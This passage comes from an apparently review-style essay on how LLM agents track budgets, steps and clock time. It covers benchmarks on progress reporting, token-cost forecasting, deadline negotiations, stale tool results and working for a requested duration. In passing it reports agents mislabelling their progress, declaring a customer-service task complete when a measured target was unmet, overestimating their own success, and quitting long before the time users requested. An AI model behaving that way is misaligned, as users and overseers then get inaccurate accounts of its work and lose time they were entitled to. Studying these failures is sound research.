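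A better way to judge an early stop is by what the agent did beforehand. *SceneActBench* (2026) describes runs in which agents wrote code for 3D scenes, with a limit of 80 steps. One agent stopped at step 19 after rendering the scene four times to check it, and its result was nearly perfect. Another stopped at step 8 without rendering anything and got the directions wrong throughout. It had 72 steps left, and a check would have taken one or two. In a third run, the agent used all 80 steps, hit twelve tool errors along the way, and still failed.

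### Agents that miss the point at which to stop

Some agents continue when they should stop. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in systems of several cooperating agents. Being unaware of the conditions for stopping accounted for 12.4% of the failures, stopping too early for 6.2% and repeating steps for 15.7%. These are shares of all failures, not of runs, so they don't give the chance that a run fails in one of these ways.

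Repeated steps, the largest of these categories, are uncertain evidence that agents lose track. An agent that remembered its earlier steps would have less reason to repeat them, but some repetition is probably a normal part of exploring. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash and found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. An agent that misses a stopping condition has usually failed to notice that the task is complete, which can happen even if it counts its steps perfectly.

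Sometimes the software running the agents is at fault rather than the model. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) catalogues problems that developers reported with such software. In one, a program kept running after one of its agents had signalled the end. In another, a chain of agents stopped after the first had finished. Someone reading only the transcript could mistake the first problem for an agent ignoring its limit and the second for an agent giving up early.

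Agents that break a limit on the number of calls seldom repeat the call after a warning. In *AgentLTL* (2026), the harness blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the agent. For rules about the order or number of calls, agents repeated the blocked call after less than 1.1% of warnings. Most violations were therefore probably not deliberate, but the result doesn't show whether the agents had miscounted their calls or had not been thinking about the limit.

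### Whether agents can say how far they have got

An obvious way to test whether an agent keeps count of its steps would be to interrupt it at various points, ask how many it has taken and compare the answer with the log. Hardly any such tests seem to have been published. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, sets a maximum number of calls for each tool, but an agent can exceed that limit without miscounting. *BAGEN* (2026) has agents forecast how many more tokens they will need, but gives them the number of completed turns in the prompt. Liu and colleagues remark that models often underestimate the resources they have used, but give no figures. If they are right, this error would lead agents to run out of resources rather than stop early.

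The closest thing to a direct test covers the stages of a task instead of its steps. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents handle simulated customer-service calls for a telecoms company and label each reply with the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and inspecting the state of the simulated system. Their literature search found no earlier benchmark that checked progress reports this way.

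Of the eleven models that did the full set of tasks, four usually left out the label. Among the rest, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. For the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels there named a stage that the agent had already left. The others declared the task complete too soon. In one run, an agent had to raise a customer's connection to at least 200 megabits per second, measured 27.5 and ended the task anyway.

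The newest models made a different error, often failing to recognize that a task was complete. GPT-6 Astra gave the right label every time in the middle of a task, once the researchers had removed some formatting that hid its labels from the scoring program. After completion, it was right only 48% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had similar trouble. All of their wrong labels after completion named an earlier stage. An agent that acted on such a label would keep working after it had finished, so this error can't explain early stopping either.

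However, an agent can give a wrong report without holding a wrong belief. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote the earlier part of each conversation themselves so that they could ask for a report at fixed points. Accuracy again fell in the middle of the task for most models, but mainly because the agents left out the report or called the next tool instead. Stating the true stage in the prompt did not generally remove this drop. An agent that fails to report an answer it has just read has a problem with reporting, so a test that asked agents for their step count would also need to check whether they report it correctly when the prompt states it.

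## Predicting how much a task will still cost

An agent that knows exactly how much of its budget is left can still run out if it underestimates how much the rest of the task will take. In the earlier example, an agent with six steps left could submit a partial fix for 10 points or attempt a four-step rebuild for 16. If the rebuild really takes seven steps, a patient agent that expects it to take four will start it, get cut off and earn nothing. A countdown wouldn't help, because the agent already knows it has six steps left.

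### Asking for a forecast in the middle of a run

*BAGEN* tested such forecasts on recorded runs. A model first worked through a task with no budget in force while the researchers logged how many tokens each step used. Then, for every step except the last, they gave the same model the transcript up to that point and asked how many more tokens the task would need. The model could answer with a range, such as 400 to 700 tokens, or with "impossible" if it thought the task could no longer succeed within a stated budget. The prompt listed what each completed step had used, so the model didn't have to keep count. The researchers asked for forecasts after the run because forecasting also uses tokens, which would have distorted the count for the task itself.

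On a run that failed or went over the budget, the right answer was "impossible". On a run that succeeded, "impossible" scored zero, and so did a range that missed the true remaining cost *R*. A range that contained *R* scored

1 − (upper end − lower end) / *R*,

or zero if that was negative. If the run really needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 1 − 300/1,000, or 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,500 also contains the true cost but scores zero, because it is as wide as the cost itself.

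This formula rewards narrow ranges, and the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, so a good forecaster might miss quite often. Suppose the task is equally likely to need anything from 500 to 1,500 more tokens. The range with the best expected score is then about 960 to 1,500, which contains the true number only 54% of the time.

The researchers used four environments:

| Environment | Task | Budget |
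|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a small grid, where some wrong pushes are irreversible | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that require facts from several documents | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repair real software in at most 160 steps | A token budget based on the median run |
| Warehouse | Manage an electronics distributor's stock and cash for about five months | Money, weeks and storage space |

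Warehouse has no natural point of success because more cash is always better, so the researchers gave each finished run a cash target and three budgets, chosen so that half the runs met them. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2 Instant, with settings that allowed little or no reasoning before each answer. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

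### Forecasts that were too low

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Even a sensible forecaster might show some of this bias. If most runs of a task cost about the same but a few cost many times more, a forecast of the most common cost will be too low more than half the time.

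Models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. These answers look somewhat worse in hindsight than they were, because a model that gives a run a 60% chance of success has good reason to call it feasible, even though it will be wrong four times in ten.

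However, models may have more information about their chances than their answers reveal. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained simple statistical classifiers on agents' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. These classifiers could predict failure from the first round of a run, much earlier than methods that monitor only what the agent does. The tasks differed from those in *BAGEN*, so the comparison is only suggestive.

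Task success was a poor guide to forecasting skill. On Search-R1, Opus 4.7 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% versus 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1% versus 36.5%). *BAGEN* reports a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and a second measure, which it describes in one place as how often ranges contained the true cost and in another as accuracy about feasibility. The published results give correlations of about 0.44 and 0.45 for these two measures, based on the 15 combinations outside Warehouse, the only ones with a success rate. With so few data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from negligible to strong.

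### Why token costs are hard to forecast

Coding agents also underestimate how many tokens they will use before they start a task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models could explore the code and run the existing tests first, but had to submit an estimate instead of a fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens, the ones a model reads.

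Input tokens are easy to underestimate because the harness sends the whole history again at every step. If a run starts with a prompt of *L* tokens and each step adds *g* more, then *n* steps use

*nL* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens in total. With a starting prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per step, 20 steps use 580,000 input tokens and 40 steps use 1.96 million. An agent that expects 20 steps but takes 40 will therefore underestimate its input by about 70%. This can't be the whole explanation for low forecasts, because *BAGEN* counts each token only once and still found them.

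Bai and colleagues' prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have anchored the models' answers. When the researchers removed the example to check this, most models failed to follow the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed them, but they underestimated token use by more than before, and the correlations between estimated and actual use fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

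Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same model can take very different routes through the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times per model, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, the most expensive run used 30 times as many tokens. Experts' estimates of how long each task would take a developer were little help in predicting token use. Of the tasks they put at over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task they put at under 15 minutes.

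Comparing the agent with an outside forecaster helps to separate this unavoidable error from the agent's own. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on records of past runs and compared its forecasts with the agents'. Both gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, which makes it easier than in *BAGEN* to tell whether the ranges were too narrow.

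| When the forecast was made | Agent's ranges that contained the true cost | Outside forecaster's ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 52.7% | 82.0% |
| During the run | 77.0% | 91.2% |

The agents were clearly overconfident. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, however, the agent's best guess at the start was nearly as good as the outside forecaster's, with an average error of 152,000 tokens compared with 144,000. During the run, the agent's average error fell only to 126,000 tokens, while the outside forecaster's fell to 80,000. This suggests that much of the initial uncertainty was unavoidable, but that the agent learned less than it could have from its own progress.

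An operator can also set limits without relying on the agent's forecast. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) describe a method that keeps adjusting upper limits on the number of steps so that a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%, succeed within them.

### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Even imperfect forecasts might save money if agents acted on them. *BAGEN* calculates the effect of stopping each recorded run when the model first answered "impossible". This would have saved between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

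The results vary a lot between environments. Models wrongly answered "impossible" 562 times on runs that would have succeeded, and 545 of these errors were in Warehouse, where the researchers had added the targets afterwards. Warehouse also had the largest savings. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved 91% of the tokens on failed runs there, but 31% on Sokoban, 20% on SWE-bench and none on Search-R1, where its runs averaged fewer than four steps. On SWE-bench, no model wrongly answered "impossible" and the savings ranged from 7% to 51%, so the rule looks safe for coding agents but often stops failed runs late.

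In Bai and colleagues' coding experiment, where the agent could explore before answering, the forecast itself cost less than 6% as much as the task with GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a question to an existing transcript should cost less, although an operator who asks it at every step pays for it each time.

Without a rule like this, agents tend to keep using tokens on tasks they can't solve. Bai and colleagues compared 100 tasks that all eight models failed with 230 that all eight solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens per task on the failed tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. Harder tasks need more work, so higher token use alone doesn't show that an agent has missed the signs of failure. But among runs of the same task, those that used the most tokens involved many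 more repeated views and edits of the same files, and they were no more accurate than runs that used fewer.

An agent may also continue for reasons unrelated to its budget. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed tools essential to a task and told models to stop if the task was no longer feasible. GPT-5.5 continued in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. In these cases the models had failed to notice that a tool was missing, and a larger budget would not have replaced it.

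### Training models to forecast

*BAGEN* also tried to train better forecasters, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and a simplified version of Sokoban. The model was first trained on 794 examples with correct answers, which raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were feasible, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The model's much lower score before training suggests that it had trouble with the answer format as well as the judgement.

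Accurate ranges were harder to learn. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost in 10.5% of the feasible cases. Training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), raised this to 47%. The midpoint of the range was typically off by 28%. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time or produced single numbers instead of ranges.

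The researchers attribute the remaining misses to a lack of reasoning ability, but the training reward may also have contributed. It used the same formula as the score, so it favoured narrow ranges even if they missed fairly often. When the researchers trained the model on examples with ranges extending 1,000 tokens either side of the true cost, its ranges contained the true cost 90% to 97% of the time. Ranges that wide are of little use with a budget of 2,500 tokens, but the result shows that training can raise the rate above 47%.

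Results in other environments were mixed, even after training on each one. The model's ranges contained the true amount 57% of the time on Search-R1 and 79% of the time for money in Warehouse, but never on SWE-bench. Skill also transferred poorly between environments. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the task they trained on. They had probably learned how much a particular kind of task usually uses, and had little general ability to predict their own use.

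### From a wrong forecast to a short-sighted choice

*BAGEN* measures what models predict, but none of the agents had to act on their forecasts under a limit. The best evidence that models act on such forecasts comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). The study offered models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

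The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so many models accepted too many jobs. Some Claude models and GPT-4.5 became much more selective after failures and earned more. Asking for estimates may have made the decisions more consistent with those estimates, and the jobs had no token budget. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can reason soundly from a forecast and choose badly because the forecast is wrong. More recent models are overconfident in the same way. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on command-line tasks before starting. On one benchmark, the average estimate was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B.

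An agent that underestimates how much of its budget a task will use will start work it can't finish and reach its limit with nothing saved, which looks more like neglect of the future than impatience. Underestimation therefore probably doesn't explain why some agents submit early with most of their budget unused.

Errors in estimating how many steps a task needs are easy to confuse with losing count of the steps left. An agent deciding whether to start a rebuild, for example, has to judge whether it has enough steps left to finish. Overestimating the steps left by three has the same effect on that decision as underestimating the steps needed by three. A display such as the Budget Tracker corrects the first error but gives no information about the steps needed. An agent that keeps overrunning with a counter in view may therefore care enough about the outcome but be bad at estimating the work.

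An agent whose forecasts are too pessimistic could look impatient, because it would give up on work that was about to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found such pessimism when they had a second copy of the model read a coding agent's work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through and estimate its chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 58%, 37% and 17%, while the agent succeeded on 27% of the tasks. The average estimate fell by 46 percentage points on runs that succeeded and by 38 on runs that failed, so an agent that stopped because of such doubts would have abandoned runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

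The other two models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, also grew less confident but were still too optimistic three quarters of the way through. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave agents 70 tool calls per coding task and asked them after each call how likely they were to succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence might have moved the other way because they were judging their own work or because their tasks were easier.

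## Deadlines in clock time

An agent can forecast its remaining work correctly and still miss a deadline because it doesn't know how much time has passed. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar studied this problem in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), using pairs of agents that had a few minutes to agree on a job offer.

### A job offer with a few minutes to agree

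One agent played a personnel manager and the other a job candidate. They negotiated seven issues, including salary, location, starting date and vacation, and each had a private table of the points it would earn for every option. On salary, one side's gain was the other's loss, but they could trade concessions on other issues. An early start earned the manager up to 4,000 points, while a late one earned the candidate at most 1,200, and vacation earned the candidate up to 4,000, while withholding it earned the manager at most 1,200. Both therefore did well if the candidate started early and got ten days off. On each turn, an agent could make an offer, accept the other side's latest offer, or walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

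Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The harness timed every message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this. The average message was 93 words, so it took about 37 seconds. The time the models spent generating text, including any reasoning, also counted toward the limit.

In the control condition, the agents read the time limit once, at the start. In the other condition, they also received a countdown on each turn, such as "137 seconds left". The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each limit in each condition.

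Pairs built on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) when they read the time limit once and 97 of 300 (32%) with the countdown. More time helped in both conditions. With 360 seconds, they closed 11% of deals without the countdown and 56% with it.

The countdown hardly changed the offers. In both conditions, the average final offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, more than twice what they would have got by walking away. The negotiations were also about the same length in words. But agents accepted an offer in 4.5% of messages with the countdown and in 0.6% without it. After allowing for the length of the deadline and the value of the offer to the agent receiving it, Sehgal and colleagues found that the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by more than six.

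### What the other conditions rule out

To test whether the agents were just poor negotiators, the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of between five and nine messages in total. GPT-5.1-chat-latest then closed 98% to 100% of deals. The timed negotiations had lasted about seven messages on average, so they had given it a similar number of chances to agree. This is strong evidence against a lack of negotiating skill. However, a message limit also makes the last chance to accept obvious, whereas an agent with 40 seconds left has to work out whether there is time for another offer and a reply.

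The artificial time added for speech doesn't explain the result either. Without it, and with time limits shortened to match, the countdown raised the share of deals closed within 30 seconds from 1% to 84%. With limits of two minutes or more, agents closed every deal with or without the countdown.

Another version replaced the countdown with a message that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The message gave no number and was the same on every turn, even when most of the time remained. Agents closed more deals with this message than with the countdown, most clearly at 360 seconds, so they were able to settle in time. Agents that saw the exact time left on every turn still failed to close about two thirds of their deals, so not knowing the time left can't fully explain why agents fail to settle.

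The countdown might also have worked just by reminding the agents of the deadline. In another condition, the researchers repeated the total time limit on every turn without giving the time used or remaining. This helped less than the countdown, so forgetting the original instruction is at most part of the problem.

Finally, the researchers told agents to track the time themselves. Before each message, an agent had to estimate how many words both sides had written, divide by 2.5 to get the elapsed seconds, subtract that from the time limit and choose its strategy based on the time left. With these instructions, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 35.7% of deals, up from 1.7% and about as many as with the countdown. The model could evidently make a useful estimate from the transcript, but without the instructions it either didn't make one or didn't act on the one it made. Part of the gain may come from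 being told to consider the remaining time when choosing a strategy.

The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini, possibly because the calculation leaves out the time spent generating text. GPT-5-mini's negotiations in the control condition averaged 378 words, or about 151 seconds of speech, while the average limit was 300 seconds. Only 12% ended in a deal, so most of them probably ran until the deadline. If so, about half the time was spent on something other than speech, most likely the 1,500 or so tokens of reasoning before each message. An agent that relied on the calculation would have estimated that it had more than two minutes left when its time ran out. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, speech accounted for about 251 seconds, so the calculation was much more accurate.

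### Models that had almost no time to bargain

Sehgal and colleagues repeated the main experiment with other models and with reasoning switched on or off. The table gives averages over the three time limits.

| Model | Deals closed, limit stated once | Deals closed, with countdown | Messages per negotiation, limit stated once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
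| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 |

Five of the ten differences remained statistically significant after correction for the ten comparisons. The differences for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 were large. The other two were rises from zero, to 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with medium reasoning and to 3.0% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning.

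Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed too few deals in either condition for its results to show much about its sense of time (a floor effect). The researchers suspect that it negotiated badly, but its long messages may also have contributed. With reasoning off, its messages averaged 208 words, or about 83 seconds of speech, so each pair had time for about three. No model that averaged fewer than 3.5 messages closed more than 4% of its deals. Claude had information about how the harness deducted time for speech, so writing such long messages was itself a poor use of time. The countdown barely shortened them.

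Qwen3-8B without reasoning had many chances to settle, but the countdown made no difference, and the researchers could not explain why. In a second scenario, where a start-up tried to hire an animator, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals without the countdown and at most 5% with it. The difference is in the same direction, but these rates are also too close to zero to add much evidence.

### Holding out too long is not impatience

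These agents kept making counteroffers until their time ran out, whereas an impatient negotiator would have accepted early, even on poor terms, to avoid waiting. They seemed to ignore the deadline, like the agent that begins a four-step rebuild with three steps left.

Waiting can be rational in a negotiation. *Bargaining with Deadlines* analyses negotiations in which each side has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know. In equilibrium, rational agents wait until the first deadline arrives, and the agent that faces it then concedes everything. In experiments, people also reach many agreements just before a deadline. The agents in the job negotiation shared a known deadline, and their mistake was letting it pass.

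The agents acted as if they had more time left than they did, but nobody asked them how much they thought remained, and they may have had no estimate at all. The countdown should have corrected either problem, yet most deals still failed, so the agents also had trouble deciding to settle when they had the correct figure. They may have planned too shallowly to work out whether another exchange would fit, or wrongly expected the other side to give way first. Separating these causes would require controls that measure the agents' beliefs as well as their choices.

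### What models do when someone is in a hurry

Other experiments confirm that models react to words about urgency. Wang and colleagues, who proposed that models treat tokens as units of time, gave six open models 2,017 questions, with and without a plea from the user to answer quickly. With the plea, answers were 10.6% shorter on average for commonsense questions, 8.4% for school mathematics and 5.5% for difficult science. Accuracy hardly changed on the commonsense and mathematics questions and rose by up to four percentage points on the science questions.

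Shorter answers don't necessarily show that a model has a sense of time. Wang and colleagues note that it may have learned to associate "quick" with "brief". Similarly, a model may interpret the urgency message in the job negotiation as a request to settle. An agent that follows such a request will meet more deadlines without knowing any better how much time is left.

In a second test, a game called BombRush, an agent searched a small grid for a bomb while a display showed how much of its 300 seconds remained. The clock was simulated, and every token the agent wrote used up some of the time. Two of the four models, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less per step as the countdown fell, but they did not do this in a version without a time limit. The deadline was generous. Only 10 of 400 runs ended because time ran out, and agents that found the bomb had more than half their time left on average.

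In a harder version, the bomb moved and agents had to give up a move to locate it. Agents ran out of time in 88 of 400 runs. Llama-3.3-70B mentioned that time was short in about 63% of its responses, but mentioned in only 9% that writing less would save time. It may have adapted without saying so, but the gap is another sign that recognizing a deadline and working out how to meet it are separate abilities.

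### Old information with a date on it

Agents also misjudge time that has already passed. An agent may rely on a three-hour-old share price because it failed to consider the price's age, even though it looks careless about the consequences. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tests for this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in which the agent looks something up with a tool and the user later asks a related question. The conversations cover 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules, which seldom change, to stock-market orders, which change within seconds. Each conversation has three versions, with different lengths of time before the last question. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from the earlier result, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

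The score averages how often an agent calls the tool when people think it should and how often it refrains when they think it shouldn't. An agent that always or never called the tool would therefore score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, including in cases where people saw no need. They seem to have become more cautious without getting much better at recognizing stale information.

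Telling the agents how much time had passed added at most four percentage points, so subtracting timestamps was not their main difficulty. They may not have considered time at all. Six Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning in less than 4% of cases, and used any word about time in less than 16%. Agents also made more tool calls in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, so they may have used the number of messages as a rough guide to elapsed time.

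A one-line reminder to be aware of the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on people's judgements greatly improved all five small models the researchers tried, including on scenarios left out of the training. The skill therefore seems learnable, though the researchers trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

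An agent can notice that a date has passed and still answer as if it hadn't. In one scenario in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, a user books a medical check-up for May 6, returns to the conversation on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The study collected 346 answers to questions like this from agents that had the current date and whose reasoning the researchers could read. In 120 of them, the agent treated the appointment as still to come, and in 116 of those it had noted in its reasoning that the date had passed. Two models accounted for 111 of these contradictions, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none, so the failure is not inherent to language models.

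Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming, from 71 of 118 to 28. Stating that the appointment's date had passed reduced it from 73 of 123 to 0. About half the answers then contained words suggesting that the appointment had taken place, although the agent could not know whether the user had gone.

This remedy probably worked better than stating the elapsed time did in TicToc because it left the agent less to work out. Advice to prepare for the appointment is obviously out of date once the appointment's date has passed, but an agent told that three hours have passed still has to judge whether its information is likely to have changed. Similarly, an agent told that it has 37 seconds left still has to decide whether to accept an offer.

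### Newer agents

Most of the models in the job negotiation date from 2025, and newer agents do adjust to a stated time limit. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Claude models used a fairly constant share of their time limit, apparently planning around the limit more than the work. With a four-hour limit, Claude Opus often stopped after about an hour on an aircraft-design task, although longer runs generally gave better results. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko directly test a different skill, working for as long as the user asks.

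Newer agents still struggle when a task continues while they think. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) compares minigames that run in real time with versions that pause for the agent. At the highest difficulty and the highest reasoning effort tested, GPT-6 Astra solved 9% of the tasks in real time and 66% of the same tasks with pauses. At the lowest reasoning effort, it solved 8% and 58%. These games test whether an agent can act fast enough, so an agent that fails may have known exactly how much time it had and still been too slow.

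## Working for a requested length of time

Users sometimes ask an agent to keep working on a task for an hour or overnight. If the agent stops after ten minutes, it looks as if it was in a hurry to finish. AgentTime, the benchmark by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, tests how well agents follow such requests. It separates three skills: *duration-following* (working for a requested length of time), *forecasting* (predicting how long a task will take) and *retrospection* (estimating afterwards how long it took).

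The benchmark has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, software engineering, computer use and machine-learning research. Each agent did every task three times from scratch, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration was usually four times the next shortest, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours across all tasks. The researchers removed the tasks' original time limits and told the agents to work for the full requested time and do the task as well as possible.

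A timer outside the agent's environment measured each run. The agents could always check the time, but they had to look it up themselves. For questions that normally come without tools, the researchers supplied a clock tool.

### How closely agents kept to the request

The main experiment compared Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration. The typical deviation in the table is the average factor by which runs were longer or shorter than requested, so 2 means twice or half the requested duration.

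| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical deviation | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The within-task slope measures how much an agent's running time changes with the time requested. If the slope is *s*, requesting *k* times as much time produces a run *k*^*s* times as long. An agent with a slope of 1 scales its running time in proportion to the request, while a slope of 0 means the running time stays the same whatever the request. Fable's slope was 0.24, so when asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it ran about 1.9 times as long (16^0.24). The slope compares runs of the same task because the researchers requested more time for harder tasks,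 which take longer anyway. If runs of different tasks were compared too, Fable's slope would appear to be 0.59.

Fable ran longer than requested 79% of the time on the shortest request for each task, with a median running time of 1.8 times the request. It stopped early 89% of the time on the longest, with a median of 0.3 times the request. Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on the shortest requests, which leave little margin. For example, an agent asked to work for 75 seconds has less than four seconds to spare, and a single step can take longer than that.

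Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, so the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. The share of runs on time fell from 5% to 1% when Fable moved to Codex, and from 61% to 27% when Astra moved to Claude Code. But Astra's slope was about 0.7 higher than Fable's in either harness, and changing the harness moved each model's slope by only about 0.15, so the gap in slope comes mostly from the model. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may have slowed Astra down, but repeating some of Fable's original runs through that provider changed its slope by only 0.06.

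The swap also revealed a clear tracking failure. Fable tended to do most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, and then counted the requested time from that check, leaving out the time it had already spent. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself against the request, and answered after fifteen. A similar omission may explain why estimating elapsed time from word counts didn't help GPT-5-mini in the job negotiation.

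### Why stopping early is weak evidence of impatience

Fable usually stopped about a third of the way through the time set in its longest requests, but it overran most of its shortest ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that it mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the user asks for. This explanation is simpler than concluding that Fable cares little about better results later, as someone who saw only the longest requests might.

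The exception is open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, where there is always more to improve. On the five such benchmarks, Fable's slope was 0.77, so requesting 16 times as much time would produce a run about 8.5 times as long. On the other 13, its slope was 0.16, so the run would be about 1.6 times as long. An agent that just wanted to finish soon would have little reason to extend its open-ended work so much.

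Fable could still stop well before the requested time on open-ended tasks. When asked to work on one programming-contest task for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61. Its running time rose roughly in proportion to the request but was only 30% to 41% of it. Fable may have misjudged the time, decided that further improvements weren't worthwhile or preferred to finish. The running times alone aren't enough to tell which.

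On most tasks, the agents also had little to gain by working longer. For all three agents, the score on the longest request was the same as on the shortest for 62% to 64% of tasks, and higher for only 23% to 25%. When more time would not raise the score, an agent loses no points by stopping early, so stopping early is not evidence of how patient the agent is.

These figures probably understate what more time could achieve. About half the tasks are scored as pass or fail, so an improvement that falls short of a pass doesn't count. Fable's scores are also a poor test of extra time, because it typically worked only about twice as long on the longest request. Astra's are a better test, because it worked about 12 times longer. It still improved on only 23% of tasks, although it spent some of that time waiting. There were exceptions, such as a computer-use task on which Fable scored 36% when asked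 for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for 60. Each agent had only one run per request, so chance may account for some of these differences.

Coding agents given no requested duration also appear to stop when they judge the work finished. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later checked each version against tests the agent had never seen. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 5.5 took a median of 54% of its steps after the code was correct, and GPT-6 Luna took 36%. Across the models and benchmarks for which they classified these extra steps, 48% to 63% were checks such as running tests.

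An agent in a hurry would probably have submitted sooner. These agents had good reason to check their work, since they couldn't see the tests that would decide their score. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent kept working, broke the code and submitted a version that failed.

### Finishing on time by waiting

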